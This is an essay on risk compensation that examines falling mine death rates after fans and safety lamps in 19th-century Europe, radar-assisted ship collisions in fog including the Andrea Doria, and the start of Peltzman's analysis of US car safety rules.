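European coal mines kept getting deeper after 1850, but in most countries the risk to each miner fell. Near Mons in Belgium, the average depth rose from 361 metres in 1856 to 437 ten years later. The depth of France's deepest mine rose from 630 metres in 1873 to over 800 by 1895. Output across Europe grew nearly sevenfold, from 63 million tons in 1850 to 426 million in 1900. The economic historians Murray and Silvestre, who assembled these figures, found that deaths per worker fell by roughly 50 to 75% everywhere but Prussia. The table also gives deaths per million tons, calculated from their figures for output per worker.

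| Country | Years | Deaths per 10,000 workers | Change | Deaths per million tons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1854, 1903 | 41.7, 12.0 | down 71% | 15.2, 4.4 | down 71% |
| France | 1853, 1901 | 38.7, 10.2 | down 74% | 26.8, 4.9 | down 82% |
| Belgium | 1851, 1902 | 21.8, 10.7 | down 51% | 17.3, 6.3 | down 64% |
| Austria | 1875, 1903 | 35.1, 7.7 | down 78% | 24.6, 4.3 | down 83% |
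| Prussia | 1852, 1903 | 16.4, 19.2 | up 17% | 11.5, 7.6 | down 34% |

These figures are for single years, so one disaster or a quiet spell can distort them. Belgium's improvement looks small partly because 1851 had unusually few deaths. Leboutte (1991), who traced Belgian deaths back to 1821, puts the average for 1851–55 at 33 per 10,000. The fall from that average is about two-thirds.

Total deaths did not fall. Britain's rate for 1854 implies roughly 950 deaths that year, and according to *‘Dancing in the halls of the rich’?* (2023), a study of British mine inspectors, accidents still killed about 1,000 miners a year between 1896 and 1907. Buddle's remark that the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" would also have fitted the second half of the century, although Britain had between three and four times as many miners by the end of it. In Prussia, where the workforce grew much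 faster and the death rate did not fall, yearly deaths rose more than tenfold.

### Faster air and the lamps it required

The usual way to ventilate a mine in 1850 was to keep a fire burning at the bottom of one shaft. Hot air rose up that shaft and drew fresh air down another and through the workings. An underground furnace cost only about £6.50 to install, while an early Belgian fan cost £244 and turned less of its power into moving air. *New process technologies in European coal production, 1850-1900* (Murray and Silvestre, 2015), the source of these figures, also shows how long British owners kept using furnaces. Of the pits in eastern Scotland that managers described as gassy, 85% still had a furnace in 1873 and 33% had one in 1883.

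Théophile Guibal, a French engineer who taught at Mons, designed the fan that most often replaced them and patented it in 1858. It was a large wheel of blades that flung air outwards. A casing around the wheel kept it from sucking the foul air back in, and the air left through an adjustable shutter and then a chimney that widened towards the top. By 1876 British mines had about 200 of these fans. One, 50 feet across, stood at Hilda colliery in South Shields, the site of the 1839 explosion.

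Faster air carried off more gas, but it also made the old lamps more dangerous wherever gas remained. *Expériences sur les lampes de sûreté* (Watteyne and Stassart, 1904) reports that engineers in the north of England tested lamps in 1867 and found that those with a single gauze, including Davy's, became unsafe in currents above 2 to 2.5 metres a second. In 1868 Davy lamps still made up 60% of the safety lamps in British mines. Moving air also blew lamps out. A miner then had to walk as far as three miles to a lamp station or relight the lamp where he stood, possibly in gas.

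By 1840 the Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler had a better safety lamp. Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp, Mueseler, c.1844* explains that the flame burned behind glass, under a metal chimney inside the gauze. Burnt gas filled the chimney and, because it could not burn again, kept the flame from spreading outside the lamp. If the surrounding air became explosive, the chimney could not clear the burnt gas fast enough, and the flame went out. In 1851 the Belgian government made the Mueseler one of four lamps permitted in gassy mines, and from 1864 it permitted only the Mueseler.

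Admirers called the Mueseler lamp "perfectly safe" in 1866, according to The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*. Belgian officials then spent five years testing it, and 10% of their trials ended in an explosion. In level currents, about 2% did, but the lamp could fail in air that rose at an angle.

All these tests used moving gas. In 1882 and 1883 Jean-Baptiste Marsaut, chief engineer of a French coal company, instead lowered lamps slowly into a jar of still gas, and the Mueseler let its flame escape about once in 60 trials. He concluded that a lamp should hold little gas relative to its area of gauze. His own lamp had two gauzes inside a metal shield, with holes placed so that no current could strike the gauze directly. When Belgian engineers tested it without the shield, flame passed through both gauzes within half a minute once the air moved faster than 4 metres a second.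 With the shield, the lamp withstood 4.5 metres a second for up to two minutes. Blegny-Mine (2022), a Belgian mining museum, gives higher limits, 8 metres a second for lamps with two bare gauzes and 15 for shielded ones, so the measured limits evidently depended a good deal on the gas and the test.

### Fans and deaths in France and Prussia

Murray and Silvestre tested whether ventilation saved lives by comparing death rates with the number of fans in France from 1880 to 1899 and in Prussia from 1867 to 1900, a total of 54 yearly observations. The French series counts steam engines that drove fans. The Prussian series covers only the Ruhr coalfield, where the number of fans rose from 20 in 1871 to 316 in 1900. Their model relates deaths per 10,000 workers to the number of fans, the price and output of coal, the passage of time and a change in each country's mining law. Some versions also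 include the previous year's number of fans, because owners might have bought fans in response to a disaster, which would make fans look useless or even harmful.

Murray and Silvestre found that more fans went with fewer deaths from explosions, whether they used the number of fans or its change from one year to the next. They detected no effect on deaths from roof falls, which ventilation does not prevent. This supports the view that the fans themselves reduced explosion deaths, because if more fans had merely been a sign of better-run mines, deaths from roof falls should have fallen too.

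The estimated size of the effect is harder to believe. In the simplest version of the estimate, each additional fan is associated with 0.15 fewer explosion deaths per 10,000 workers. The Ruhr added 296 fans, which would mean 44 fewer deaths per 10,000, yet explosions killed fewer than 4 in 10,000 Prussian miners in an average year. The estimate makes sense only if something else, such as rising output, was increasing deaths nearly as fast as fans were reducing them. Fans and output both grew over time, and 54 observations are too few to separate their effects well.

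The regressions include fans but not lamps, because Murray and Silvestre found no comparable counts of lamps. Mines that installed fans probably bought better lamps too, so some of the estimated effect of fans may be due to lamps.

The model also holds coal output constant, which limits what it can show about offsetting behaviour. If fans encouraged owners to dig more coal, and this made the work more dangerous, the model would attribute that harm to output rather than to fans. Higher output did go with more deaths per worker. Murray and Silvestre suggest that Prussian owners took on temporary miners in busy years, and that these men made more mistakes. The estimate for fans is therefore closer to their engineering effect than to their net effect after owners responded.

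Murray and Silvestre also could not observe how hard or how carefully miners worked. The statistics omit, for example, the relighting of lamps underground, which Belgian law forbade. *Les accidents du grisou* (1910) describes such offences as extremely numerous and says that still more went undiscovered. Most took place in mines thought to have little gas. Miners may well have taken more risks where they felt safer, but without counts of offences from before and after a mine got better equipment, there is no way to tell whether the equipment made them bolder.

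### The same number of deaths for nearly twice the coal

In 1885 nearly 100,000 people worked in France's coal mines, and 169 of them died in accidents. By 1903 the workforce had grown by two-thirds and output had risen from 18 to 33 million tons. The number of deaths had hardly changed, so deaths per worker and per ton had both fallen.

| Measure | 1885 | 1903 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 169 | about 169 | almost none |
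| Deaths per million tons | 9.4 | 5.1 | down 45% |
| Deaths per 10,000 workers | 17 | 10 | down 40% |
| Explosion deaths per 10,000 workers | 4.2 | 0.6 | down 85% |

Measured by deaths per year, the offset share would be 1, but the industry had many reasons to grow besides safer equipment. A French miner was clearly safer in 1903 than in 1885.

Fans and lamps can explain only part of this. Explosion deaths fell by about 3.6 per 10,000 workers, roughly half of the total improvement. The rest came from fewer deaths in other kinds of accident, on which better air and light had less effect. Writers at the time credited stronger ropes, hooks that released the lift cage if the engine wound it too far, and catches that held the cage if the rope broke.

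The choice of dates also makes France's record look better, because it leaves out the explosion at Courrières in March 1906. That explosion killed 1,099 miners, as many as all French coal mining accidents would have killed in six and a half years at the earlier rate. In 1882 two eminent French scientists, Mallard and Le Chatelier, had wrongly concluded that coal dust could not explode without firedamp, and French researchers accepted their conclusion for decades.

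### Inspectors and inventors

The historian Oliver MacDonagh credited government inspectors with making mines safer. Parliament created the first four inspector posts in 1850, and acts of 1860 and 1872 extended the government's power to enter mines and assess their dangers. MacDonagh pointed out that deaths from explosions had fallen, while deaths from falling roofs and walls had risen. He thought inspectors could prevent deaths from explosions but not from falls. His account fitted his wider view, as Mills summarises it, that industrialisation left the state little choice but to take on new duties.

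Murray and Silvestre dispute both the facts and the timing. The British death rate from roof falls dropped by a third in the two decades before 1872. The overall rate had more than halved by then, and it rose in the first years after the 1872 act, which set up something like modern inspection. Explosion deaths did not approach zero until the 1890s. In France, the death rate from explosions peaked around 1890, about a decade after the government began requiring owners to send their safety plans to Paris. The regressions also count against MacDonagh's division of labour, since closer inspection in Prussia after 1892 was associated with fewer deaths from roof falls, which he thought inspectors could not prevent.

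The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because it depends on inspection having had little effect before 1872. Inspectors had been visiting British mines since 1850, so they were already at work during the large fall in deaths before 1872. It is doubtful that they caused much of it, however, because there were so few of them, only 12 for the whole United Kingdom in 1870. They also needed the Home Office's permission to prosecute an owner or manager, and the fines were small. J. M. Foster, a miner, wrote in 1885 that in nearly twenty years in the pits he had never seen an inspector, above ground or below.

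*‘Dancing in the halls of the rich’?* offers what seems the better answer, that governments regulated partly to make owners adopt the new devices. If so, inspection and technology are not rival explanations. At Llanerch colliery in Wales, an inspector pressed the owners to replace naked lights with safety lamps but could not compel them. They promised to do so but delayed, with the support of miners who did not want the lamps. In 1890 a naked light ignited gas there and killed 176 people, three-quarters of a century after Davy invented his safety lamp.

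Belgium's rule making the Mueseler lamp compulsory got a good lamp into the gassiest mines early, and Leboutte credits it with much of the fall in Belgian deaths. But the government kept other types out until 1904, two decades after Marsaut had exposed the Mueseler's weakness. British and Prussian commissions declined to recommend a single compulsory design, and the Prussians explained that requiring one would end improvement.

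### Why owners did not use up the gain

Before 1850 some owners relied on the Davy lamp instead of improving their ventilation. By the 1890s a well-equipped gassy mine had a fan, shielded lamps and explosives that burned too cool to ignite firedamp. If one safeguard failed, another might still prevent a disaster. These added safeguards are the most natural explanation for the fall in explosion deaths. They do not explain why owners didn't respond by sending miners into coal so gassy that the risk rose back to its old level.

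Deeper mines may have become safer partly because gas was no longer the main limit on depth. A deeper mine also needed stronger pumps and ropes, even if its air was safe. The average depth of mines near Mons rose by about a fifth in ten years, and the French depth record rose by about a quarter in 22 years. Both increases were modest compared with the growth in output, which owners achieved mainly by hiring more miners. Below about 300 metres, owners often had to stop leaving pillars of coal and adopt longwall mining, in which a team cuts along a single face about 100 metres wide and packs waste stone behind it to support the roof. Longwall workings were safer because they were easier to ventilate and less likely to collapse.

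A little direct evidence comes from Scotland, where the pits that changed to fans between 1873 and 1878 were mostly those that were already deep, whether or not they were gassy. Buddle's owners, by contrast, had reopened abandoned mines because they had the lamp. Belgium was probably different from Scotland, since Murray and Silvestre believe that its deep and very gassy coal could not have been reached without better ventilation.

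Limits on depth can explain why owners did not cancel the gain in safety by taking more risks, but not the gain itself, so both explanations are probably needed. Prussia's death rate rose by two-thirds between mid-century and 1870 and began to fall only in the mid-1880s, but this is weak evidence that riskier mining cancelled the benefit there. Explosions caused only about 13% of Prussian mining deaths in the years Murray and Silvestre studied, so even perfect lamps and fans would have made little difference to the total. Leboutte blames a workforce with no tradition of mining, which is plausible because Prussian coal output grew more than twentyfold in fifty years. Owners were hiring to meet the demand for coal, and there is no sign that they hired faster because they had fans.

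## Ship radar and speed in fog

A ship's master could take advantage of radar at once by keeping the engines at full speed in fog, whereas a mine owner had to sink a shaft or reopen old workings to take advantage of a better lamp. Radar was first used in wartime to find enemy ships and aircraft, and merchant ships adopted it gradually after 1945. *Collision Avoidance at Sea in the Mid-20th Century* (Kemp, Bechley and colleagues, 2012) reports that few merchant ships had radar in the middle of the century, and that masters who did have it often thought it distracted officers from keeping a proper lookout.

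In the 1950s people began to speak of "radar-assisted collisions". Kemp's 1973 thesis, *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, uses the phrase for collisions between ships that changed course or speed after detecting each other by radar, and that would have passed clear if neither had done so. Masters who trusted radar might neglect the complementary safeguard of slow speed in fog. But radar could also contribute to a collision when nobody had decided to take more risk.

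### What the screen showed

A typical radar set of the 1950s showed its own ship as a fixed point in the middle of a round screen, with other ships as bright spots around it. Because the centre stayed still while the ship moved, stationary objects appeared to move instead. An anchored lightship moved down the screen at the observer's own speed, while a ship steaming alongside at the same speed stayed still. The track of an echo across the screen therefore combined the other ship's movement with the observer's own, and did not show the other ship's actual course.

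To separate them, an officer had to plot, marking the echo's position at measured times and then adding back his own ship's movement. Suppose we are heading north at 15 knots (nautical miles an hour) and take two readings 12 minutes apart.

| | Miles to the east | Miles to the north |
|---|---|---|
| Echo at 10:00 | 3 | 6 |
| Echo at 10:12 | 2 | 4 |
| Movement on the screen | −1 | −2 |
| Our own movement | 0 | +3 |
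| Other ship's real movement | −1 | +1 |

The other ship is heading north-west at about 7 knots, and we are catching up with it as it crosses ahead of us. On the screen, though, its echo comes down towards us, as if the ship were heading roughly south. In both readings the echo is twice as far north of us as it is east, so its direction from us hasn't changed, while its distance has fallen from 6.7 miles to 4.5. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in another 24 minutes.

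An officer could get this warning without drawing anything, by noting the other ship's compass bearing and distance every few minutes. If the bearing stays steady while the distance shrinks, the ships are on course to collide. F. J. Wylie, a retired Royal Navy captain who advised British shipowners on radar, found that very few ships in collisions had kept even this record.

In *Professional Notes, Notebook and Progress* (1963), Wylie described an encounter much like two or three real ones. Ships A and B detect each other 15.4 miles apart, on courses that are not quite opposite. A's crew expects B to pass on the right, while B's crew expects A to pass on the left and turns 5 degrees to the right to widen the gap. The gap does not widen as it should, so B's crew turns another 5 degrees, then 5 more, then 10. After each turn A appears further to the left of B's bow, which looks safe, but much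 of that change comes from B's turning. A's compass bearing shifts by only about 10 degrees in 54 minutes. With 0.7 miles left, B's crew puts the rudder hard over, and A hits B amidships. If B had kept its original course and speed, the ships would have passed 1.6 miles apart.

### The rule on moderate speed

International rules had long required ships to go at a "moderate speed" in fog, and required a steamship to stop its engines if its crew heard a fog signal from ahead and did not know where the other ship was. The rules gave no figure for moderate speed. A liner engineer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in January 1957 said the test was whether a ship could stop within half the visibility, so that two ships meeting head-on would both stop in time. By visibility he meant the distance a person could see, however far the radar reached.

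An international conference on safety at sea, held in London in 1948, left the rule unchanged. The delegates declared in Recommendation 19 that having radar in no way relieved a master of his duties under the rules, particularly those on fog signals and moderate speed. *Radar and the Collision Regulations* (1959) complained that navigators had found no constructive guidance in this, and that accidents had multiplied. The rules about which ship should give way applied only to ships in sight of each other. A master who picked up a radar echo in fog therefore knew that he should be going slowly, but had no rule for which way to turn.

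The courts had the same difficulty. Kemp reports that in practically every collision between two ships in fog, they found that immoderate speed had at least contributed. Wylie thought they gave speed too much weight and that the real cause was often an unwise turn, which the rules allowed. Speed was almost the only thing a court could blame a master for in fog, so these judgments are poor evidence that radar made ships go faster.

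### The *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm*

On the evening of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was approaching New York with 1,706 people aboard, while the smaller Swedish liner *Stockholm* was outbound. PBS's *Andrea Doria* reconstructs what happened on both ships' bridges.

The *Andrea Doria* had been in patchy fog since mid-afternoon, at times too thick to see the bow from the bridge. Captain Piero Calamai had posted a lookout and closed the watertight doors, but had slowed only a little, because he had a schedule to keep and was confident that radar would warn him in time. A plot in Kemp's thesis puts the ship's speed at 23 knots. The engineer reached almost the same figure by calculating that the ship would have had to average 22.5 knots from the collision site to dock at the time given in the New York newspapers.

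The *Stockholm* was doing 18 knots, its full speed, under a clear moonlit sky. Its 26-year-old third officer, Johan-Ernst Carstens-Johannsen, was in charge of the bridge and did not suspect a fogbank ahead.

At about 10:45 p.m. the *Andrea Doria*'s radar picked up a ship 17 miles away and 4 degrees to the right of her bow. At a combined speed of some 40 knots, the two ships would meet in about 25 minutes. Plotting radar echoes was not routine on the Italian Line, and nobody on the bridge plotted this one. Calamai and his officers judged by eye that the other ship would pass on their right, and Calamai began to think it was a small coastal vessel that would soon turn north.

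Carstens-Johannsen detected the *Andrea Doria* at 12 miles, slightly to his left, and did plot her. By the time he had finished, she was less than 6 miles away, and he expected her to pass less than a mile to his left. He planned to widen the gap by turning right once he saw her lights, and wondered why they did not appear.

The two sightings do not contradict each other. When two ships' courses are not quite opposite, the first can have the second slightly to its right while the second has the first slightly to its left. Wylie's ships A and B started in that position. There may well have been an error, but the sightings alone do not establish PBS's conclusion that one of the radars, or one of the men reading them, was wrong.

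At about 11:05, with the ships 3.5 miles apart, Calamai turned 4 degrees to the left to give the other ship more room. Wylie later suggested that a ship should already have slowed down by a critical distance of perhaps a tenth of the combined speed, or 4 miles in this case. By that standard, Calamai's first response came too late, and it was far too small for the other ship's crew to notice on radar.

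The ships sighted each other about 2 miles apart, three minutes before they collided. Carstens-Johannsen turned sharply right, as he had planned, but did not sound the whistle signal for a turn, and then went to answer the telephone. Calamai saw from the changing pattern of lights that the other ship was turning towards him, and ordered full left rudder, hoping to outrun it. Each ship was now turning into the other's path. The *Stockholm*'s bow tore open seven of the *Andrea Doria*'s eleven decks just after 11:10. The Italian liner sank the next morning. Forty-six people aboard her died, nearly all from injuries in the collision itself, and five of the *Stockholm*'s crew also died.

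The owners gave incompatible accounts. Time magazine reported the Swedish version, in which visibility was good, the ships were about to pass safely left side to left side, and the *Andrea Doria* suddenly veered across the *Stockholm*'s bow. In the Italian version, the night was dark and foggy, the ships were about to pass right side to right side, and the *Stockholm*'s crew turned without checking where the other ship was. Each company accused the other of going too fast and using its radar badly. The Italian Line sued for $25 million, while the Swedish company asked a court to limit its liability to about $3 million.

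The companies then settled out of court, so no court ruled on who was to blame. *Remembering the Andrea Doria* (Sieg, 2018) names over-reliance on radar as a major cause, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. WorkBoat's *Learning from experience part III* calls the accident a "classic radar-assisted collision" and blames the crews on watch on both ships.

### Whether radar made ships go faster

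Calamai trusted his radar, but the collision is a case of offsetting behaviour only if he would have gone more slowly without it. The engineer's experience gives some reason to doubt that he would have. The engineer had made about 200 Atlantic crossings, mostly as an officer on large American liners and largely before they had radar, and he could not remember his ship ever slowing down for fog in the open sea. The crew would stand ready to reverse the engines while the ship carried on at full speed, even though she would travel three or four miles before they could stop and reverse her.

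The engineer blamed the shipping companies. Liners had to run at close to top speed to keep to their schedules, each hour's delay cost thousands of dollars, and a captain who was habitually late would soon lose his job. He also distrusted claims that ships had slowed down. The *Ile de France*, which rescued most of the *Andrea Doria*'s passengers, had reportedly slowed to 17 knots in the fog that night, but he calculated that the ship had covered 225 miles in ten hours, an average of 22.5 knots.

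If he was right, radar could not have made the Atlantic liners much faster in fog, because they were already going as fast as they could. But his ships may not have been typical, and cargo ships had looser schedules.

Wylie's study of 16 well-documented fog collisions allows a rough comparison of ships with and without radar. Both ships were using radar in 11 of the collisions, and only one was in the other five. In his table, 17 of the 27 ships with radar were still at full speed three minutes before impact. Of the five without it, three were at half speed, one was going slowly, and one kept up full speed until it heard the other ship's fog signal.

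The ships without radar were all cargo ships, so a fairer comparison leaves out the liners and tankers. Among cargo ships with radar, 8 of 13 were at full speed three minutes before the collision, compared with at most one of the five without it. This fits Wylie's view that the ships in his sample behaved in a way that would have been "highly improbable without radar".

Five ships is a very small sample, and a sample of collisions leaves out every ship that went fast and arrived safely. Witnesses also had good reason to understate their speed, and Cockcroft (1982), in *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions*, warns that their evidence is particularly unreliable on this point. Even so, the difference is large and in the expected direction. Radar probably encouraged many cargo ships to keep going fast in fog but had less effect on the liners.

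### Collisions per fog day

Estimates of how the number of collisions changed differ enormously. *The Statistics of Collisions at Sea* (1963) reports that north-west European waters had 1.2 collisions per day of fog in 1959 and that this rate was not rising significantly at the time. *Human Factors and the Collision Problem* (1969) reports that collisions per fog day had risen about thirtyfold in the fifteen years since radar came into use, and takes this as evidence that mariners were relying on radar to avoid collisions.

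The two figures can hardly both be right for the same waters and the same kind of collision. If the rate was 1.2 collisions per foggy day in 1959 and then rose thirtyfold, it would have reached 36. Three such days would have produced more collisions than Lloyd's reported for open sea and coastal waters worldwide in any year from 1956 to 1980. If the rise came earlier and ended at 1.2, the rate must have started at one collision per 25 days of fog, and most of the increase must have come before the period in which the 1963 paper found no significant change.

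The thirtyfold figure may count only collisions involving ships with radar, as the 1963 figure seems to. That count would rise steeply as radar spread from a few ships to most of them, even if radar changed nobody's behaviour. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than a thirtyfold rise in danger. According to the 1969 paper itself, the number of ships in collisions had settled at about 1,700 a year, or 7% of the world fleet.

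That total is much higher than Cockcroft's because it includes minor bumps in docks and rivers. Cockcroft counted only collisions at sea between ships of over 100 tons that were on passage, and found no dramatic change over 25 years.

| Years | Collisions in Lloyd's reports | Collisions with both ships over 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–60 | 359 | 228 |
| 1961–65 | 398 | 232 |
| 1966–70 | 404 | 236 |
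| 1971–75 | 362 | 217 |
| 1976–80 | 334 | 194 |

Meanwhile, the fleet was growing. A report with nearly the same title as the 1963 paper, *Statistics of Collisions at Sea*, reports that the number of ships grew by almost 100% in twenty years, with no increase in the incidence of collisions at sea. At that pace, the fleet would have grown by about 40% in the 1960s, while Cockcroft's count rose by 13% between the first and third rows of the table. Collisions per ship would have fallen by about a fifth, mostly before traffic lanes could have had much effect.

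Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, counts 60 collisions in the English Channel in the eight years up to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. He suggests that the increase was quite likely due to radar, which let mariners take greater risks than the equipment could make safe, and remarks that they would do better to go back to foghorns alone.

But much of the increase could have come from traffic. If the number of ships in the Channel grew as fast as the world fleet, it rose by about a third between Phillips's two periods. Encounters between ships increase roughly with the square of the traffic, so they would have risen by about 74%. Collisions rose by 57%, so each encounter would have become slightly less likely to end in one. However, the Channel may not have followed the world fleet, and traffic figures are disputed. Cockcroft, in *The Dover Strait Traffic Separation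 Scheme*, challenged a later estimate that ferry crossings might have risen by as much as 71% since 1972.

Many ships also already had radar in Phillips's first period, so he was not comparing years with and without it. The figures needed for that comparison may not exist. In June 1956, a member of the British Parliament asked how many fog accidents involving large ships there had been in the Channel and the North Sea, and how this compared with the years before the war. The transport minister answered that there had been 16 such collisions in two years, not counting those between foreign ships, and that he had no comparable pre-war figures (Hansard, 1956).

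At least one ship had radar in 11 of the 16 collisions. Whether this counts against radar depends on how common it was. If 44% of large ships carried radar and it made no difference to safety, at least one ship would have had it in about 11 of 16 collisions anyway. The minister also said that excessive speed might have been a factor in only two cases, which is hard to reconcile with the courts' habit of finding it in nearly all of them.

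Incomplete reporting and growing ship size make the comparison harder. Brief entries in Lloyd's reports often left out the weather. They mentioned poor visibility in just over 40% of cases, while Cockcroft found it in 68% of the cases for which he had details. Ships were also getting bigger, which made each collision more serious even if collisions were no more frequent. Accidents had grown more slowly than tonnage, but *Radar and the Collision Regulations* cited ships' size and speed as reasons not to be reassured by this.

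An offset share for radar cannot be calculated, because nobody knows what the collision rate would have been without it or how large its engineering effect was. The thirtyfold rise almost certainly does not measure an increase in danger, and the worldwide figures suggest that sailing became somewhat safer per ship. But collisions in fog remained common, even though most of the ships involved could now detect each other miles away.

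### Speed, misread screens and opposite turns

*Collision at Sea despite Radar* (Wylie, 1957) divided the reasons for these collisions into two groups. Some navigators did not make full use of their equipment. Others faced new problems of behaviour, because radar showed them ships they could not see by eye. Speed is a third explanation, and the only one that is clearly offsetting behaviour.

Misreading the screen can cause a collision even if the master is as cautious as ever, and the remedy is more skill or a better display. In Wylie's 16 cases, only one or two ships kept a timed record of bearings and distances. Some officers seem to have watched a short-range display and first seen the other ship when it was only a mile or two away.

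Two masters can also read their radar screens fairly well and still turn their ships into each other, because neither knows what the other is about to do. Wylie found three ships that made a series of small turns, as B did in his example, and eight that made a violent turn at the last moment. Without radar, ships like A and B would often have passed without either master knowing the other ship was there. If radar leads them to collide, this raises the offset share, although neither master chose to accept more danger.

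Cockcroft's records show which kinds of encounter went wrong.

| How the ships approached | Collisions in clear weather | Collisions in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each within 15 degrees of the other's bow | 59 | 357 |
| Crossing at a wider angle | 108 | 119 |
| Overtaking | 60 | 21 |

Nearly three-quarters of the collisions in poor visibility were between ships approaching almost head-on, compared with about a quarter in clear weather. Allowing for how rarely ships are in fog, Cockcroft estimated that fog made such encounters several hundred times as likely to end in a collision. In most of these collisions, neither ship turned appreciably until very late. Several collisions happened because one ship turned right when the two would otherwise have passed safely right side to right side. The Italian Line accused the *Stockholm* of doing this.

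A small error in bearing is most likely to make the other ship appear on the wrong side when the ships meet nearly head-on, and that is also when two turns are most likely to cancel out. Speed matters most in these encounters too, because the ships' speeds add up, whereas an overtaking ship in fog approaches slowly enough to be seen and avoided. Cockcroft's table therefore can't show which cause was most important, and they probably worked together. At 40 knots combined, the ships covered half the available distance while Carstens-Johannsen made one plot. At 15 knots, he would have had time to make several and notice if the other ship changed course.

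Wylie concluded that ships had collided mainly because their crews chose to go too close and too fast. This seems right for his 16 cases, since he found nothing to stop most of the crews from keeping further apart or slowing down. It doesn't follow that radar caused all of the excess speed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents of this kind differently. According to Montes de Oca and Madariaga, in *The Influence of the Induced Maritime Accidents on the Maritime Safety* (2013), he argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, because small failures combine in ways that designers and operators did not foresee, even if each has a backup. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one culprit, and some attempted repairs only make the system riskier. His argument fits the opposite turns well, since each was a sensible response to what the officers on that bridge believed.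 It is less convincing about speed, because the danger of doing 23 knots in fog was well known and was the reason for the rule.

Montes de Oca and Madariaga combine Perrow's theory with commercial pressure and Wilde's risk homeostasis. They argue that the *Andrea Doria* would have gone more slowly without radar, but offer no evidence of how liners were operated before radar. Their emphasis on commercial pressure is better supported, since the engineer described the same pressure from experience.

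### Traffic lanes, new rules and better plotting

If near head-on meetings are the most dangerous in fog, one solution is to have fewer of them. In 1967 a voluntary scheme in the Dover Strait began to separate ships going in opposite directions into lanes, like the two sides of a road. After a series of disasters in the Channel in 1971, governments moved faster towards making such schemes compulsory, which they did in 1977 (HM Coastguard, *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services*).

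The early results of the traffic separation scheme in the Dover Strait were unclear. *Traffic Separation in the Dover Strait* compares the 44 months before the scheme with the 44 months after it. The collision rate stayed about the same, although there were fewer collisions per fog day. The numbers were too small to be statistically significant. Oudet, in *Reversal of the Traffic Flow in the Dover Strait*, describes a significant drop followed by a rise, though not to the pre-1967 level.

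Compulsion did not immediately reduce collisions either. Dare and Lewison counted six in the area in the first half of 1979, or one a month, a rate the strait had not seen since 1969. Two more followed in the next four months. The period is short, so this may have been bad luck.

Over a longer period, the evidence favours the lanes. Cockcroft attributed much of the improvement off north-west Europe to them, and worldwide collisions fell by 17% between 1966–70 and 1976–80. Before the lanes, over 80% of collisions in the Dover Strait happened in poor visibility. This share later declined, though partly because there was less fog. Lanes reduce dangerous meetings even if masters are no more careful than before, but ships in the same lane still overtake each other in fog and sometimes collide.

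A conference in 1960 tried to influence masters directly by changing the rules. The delegates agreed that a ship detecting another ahead by radar could take early and substantial action to stay clear, and should stop its engines if this failed. They also advised that a ship with radar might have reason to go more slowly than one without it, because radar could reveal other ships nearby. They did not say whether an empty screen justified going faster, but they warned that radar might miss small vessels and icebergs.

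In 1972 another conference replaced "moderate speed" with "safe speed" and gave more guidance on how to judge it. Kemp thought the new term was worse. He argued that no speed is completely safe in the Channel on a foggy night, so a court might judge a ship's speed by whether it had collided. The new rules took effect in July 1977. Lloyd's reported an average of 72 collisions a year in 1974–76 and 68 in 1978–80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

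The British delegation had preferred training as the remedy in 1960. It claimed that every collision of a radar-fitted ship investigated in Britain had involved a flagrant breach of the existing rules, so navigators needed attention rather than the rules. Sieg credits the *Andrea Doria* disaster with making compulsory radar training more systematic and widespread. Better training should have reduced misreadings, but no counts separate its effect from that of the lanes or the new rules.

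Automatic plotters were meant to do the same, with a machine working out the geometry. Wylie went back to old court cases and asked whether the encounters would have developed as badly if one or both ships had carried a fully automatic plotter. Such exercises help to estimate the plotters' engineering effect, but we can't tell from them whether masters who had plotters would have gone faster or passed closer to other ships.

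Evidence on how navigators now judge a safe speed comes largely from accident investigations, which cover only the cases where they misjudged it. But the investigations do show that crews do not always use the equipment they have. In a fog collision described in The Navigator's *WATCHOUT* (2024), a trawler had received a new radar only days before. The skipper left the wheelhouse to supervise the sorting of the catch, and nobody was watching the radar screen.

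Some shipping companies no longer leave the matter entirely to the officer's judgment. MSIU's *Safety Investigations by Other Countries MV Gas Arctic* (2022), from Malta's marine accident investigators, summarises a British inquiry into a collision between the *Spring Bok* and the *Gas Arctic*. Both ships' safety systems called for a set of precautions once visibility fell to 3 miles or less. Each ship had identified the other by radar and by AIS, which broadcasts a ship's identity and position, but neither officer on watch fully assessed whether the ships would collide.

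## Peltzman's study of American car safety rules and the tests that followed

Records of driving on American roads are far better than records of shipping in fog. Officials count deaths and miles driven every year, and engineers have estimated how many lives each safety device in a car should save. Economists can therefore at least try to make the comparison that nobody could make for radar. Peltzman made the first well-known attempt in 1975, and researchers still argue about it.

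Peltzman studied a set of federal rules from the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the required equipment: seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Only the brakes make a crash less likely. The other devices protect a car's occupants in a crash but do nothing for pedestrians.

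### A forecast of the roads without regulation

Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. To check this, Peltzman fitted an equation to national figures from 1947 to 1965, before the rules. The equation related the death rate to income, alcohol consumption, average speed, the proportion of young people, the cost of having an accident and a steady trend over time. He then put the figures for later years into the equation to forecast the death rate without regulation. The gap between this forecast and the actual death rate was his estimate of the rules' effect.

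He found practically no gap. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman said he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His figures also implied that the rules had saved some car occupants, while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased.

A made-up example shows how these results fit together. Suppose 1,200 people a year would die without the rules, 960 of them in cars and 240 outside. If nobody drives differently, the devices prevent 200 of the deaths in cars. But if drivers respond by having 20% more crashes of every kind, the total goes back to 1,200.

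| Deaths per year | No rules | Rules, same driving | Rules, 20% more crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside cars | 960 | 760 | 912 |
| Outside cars | 240 | 240 | 288 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

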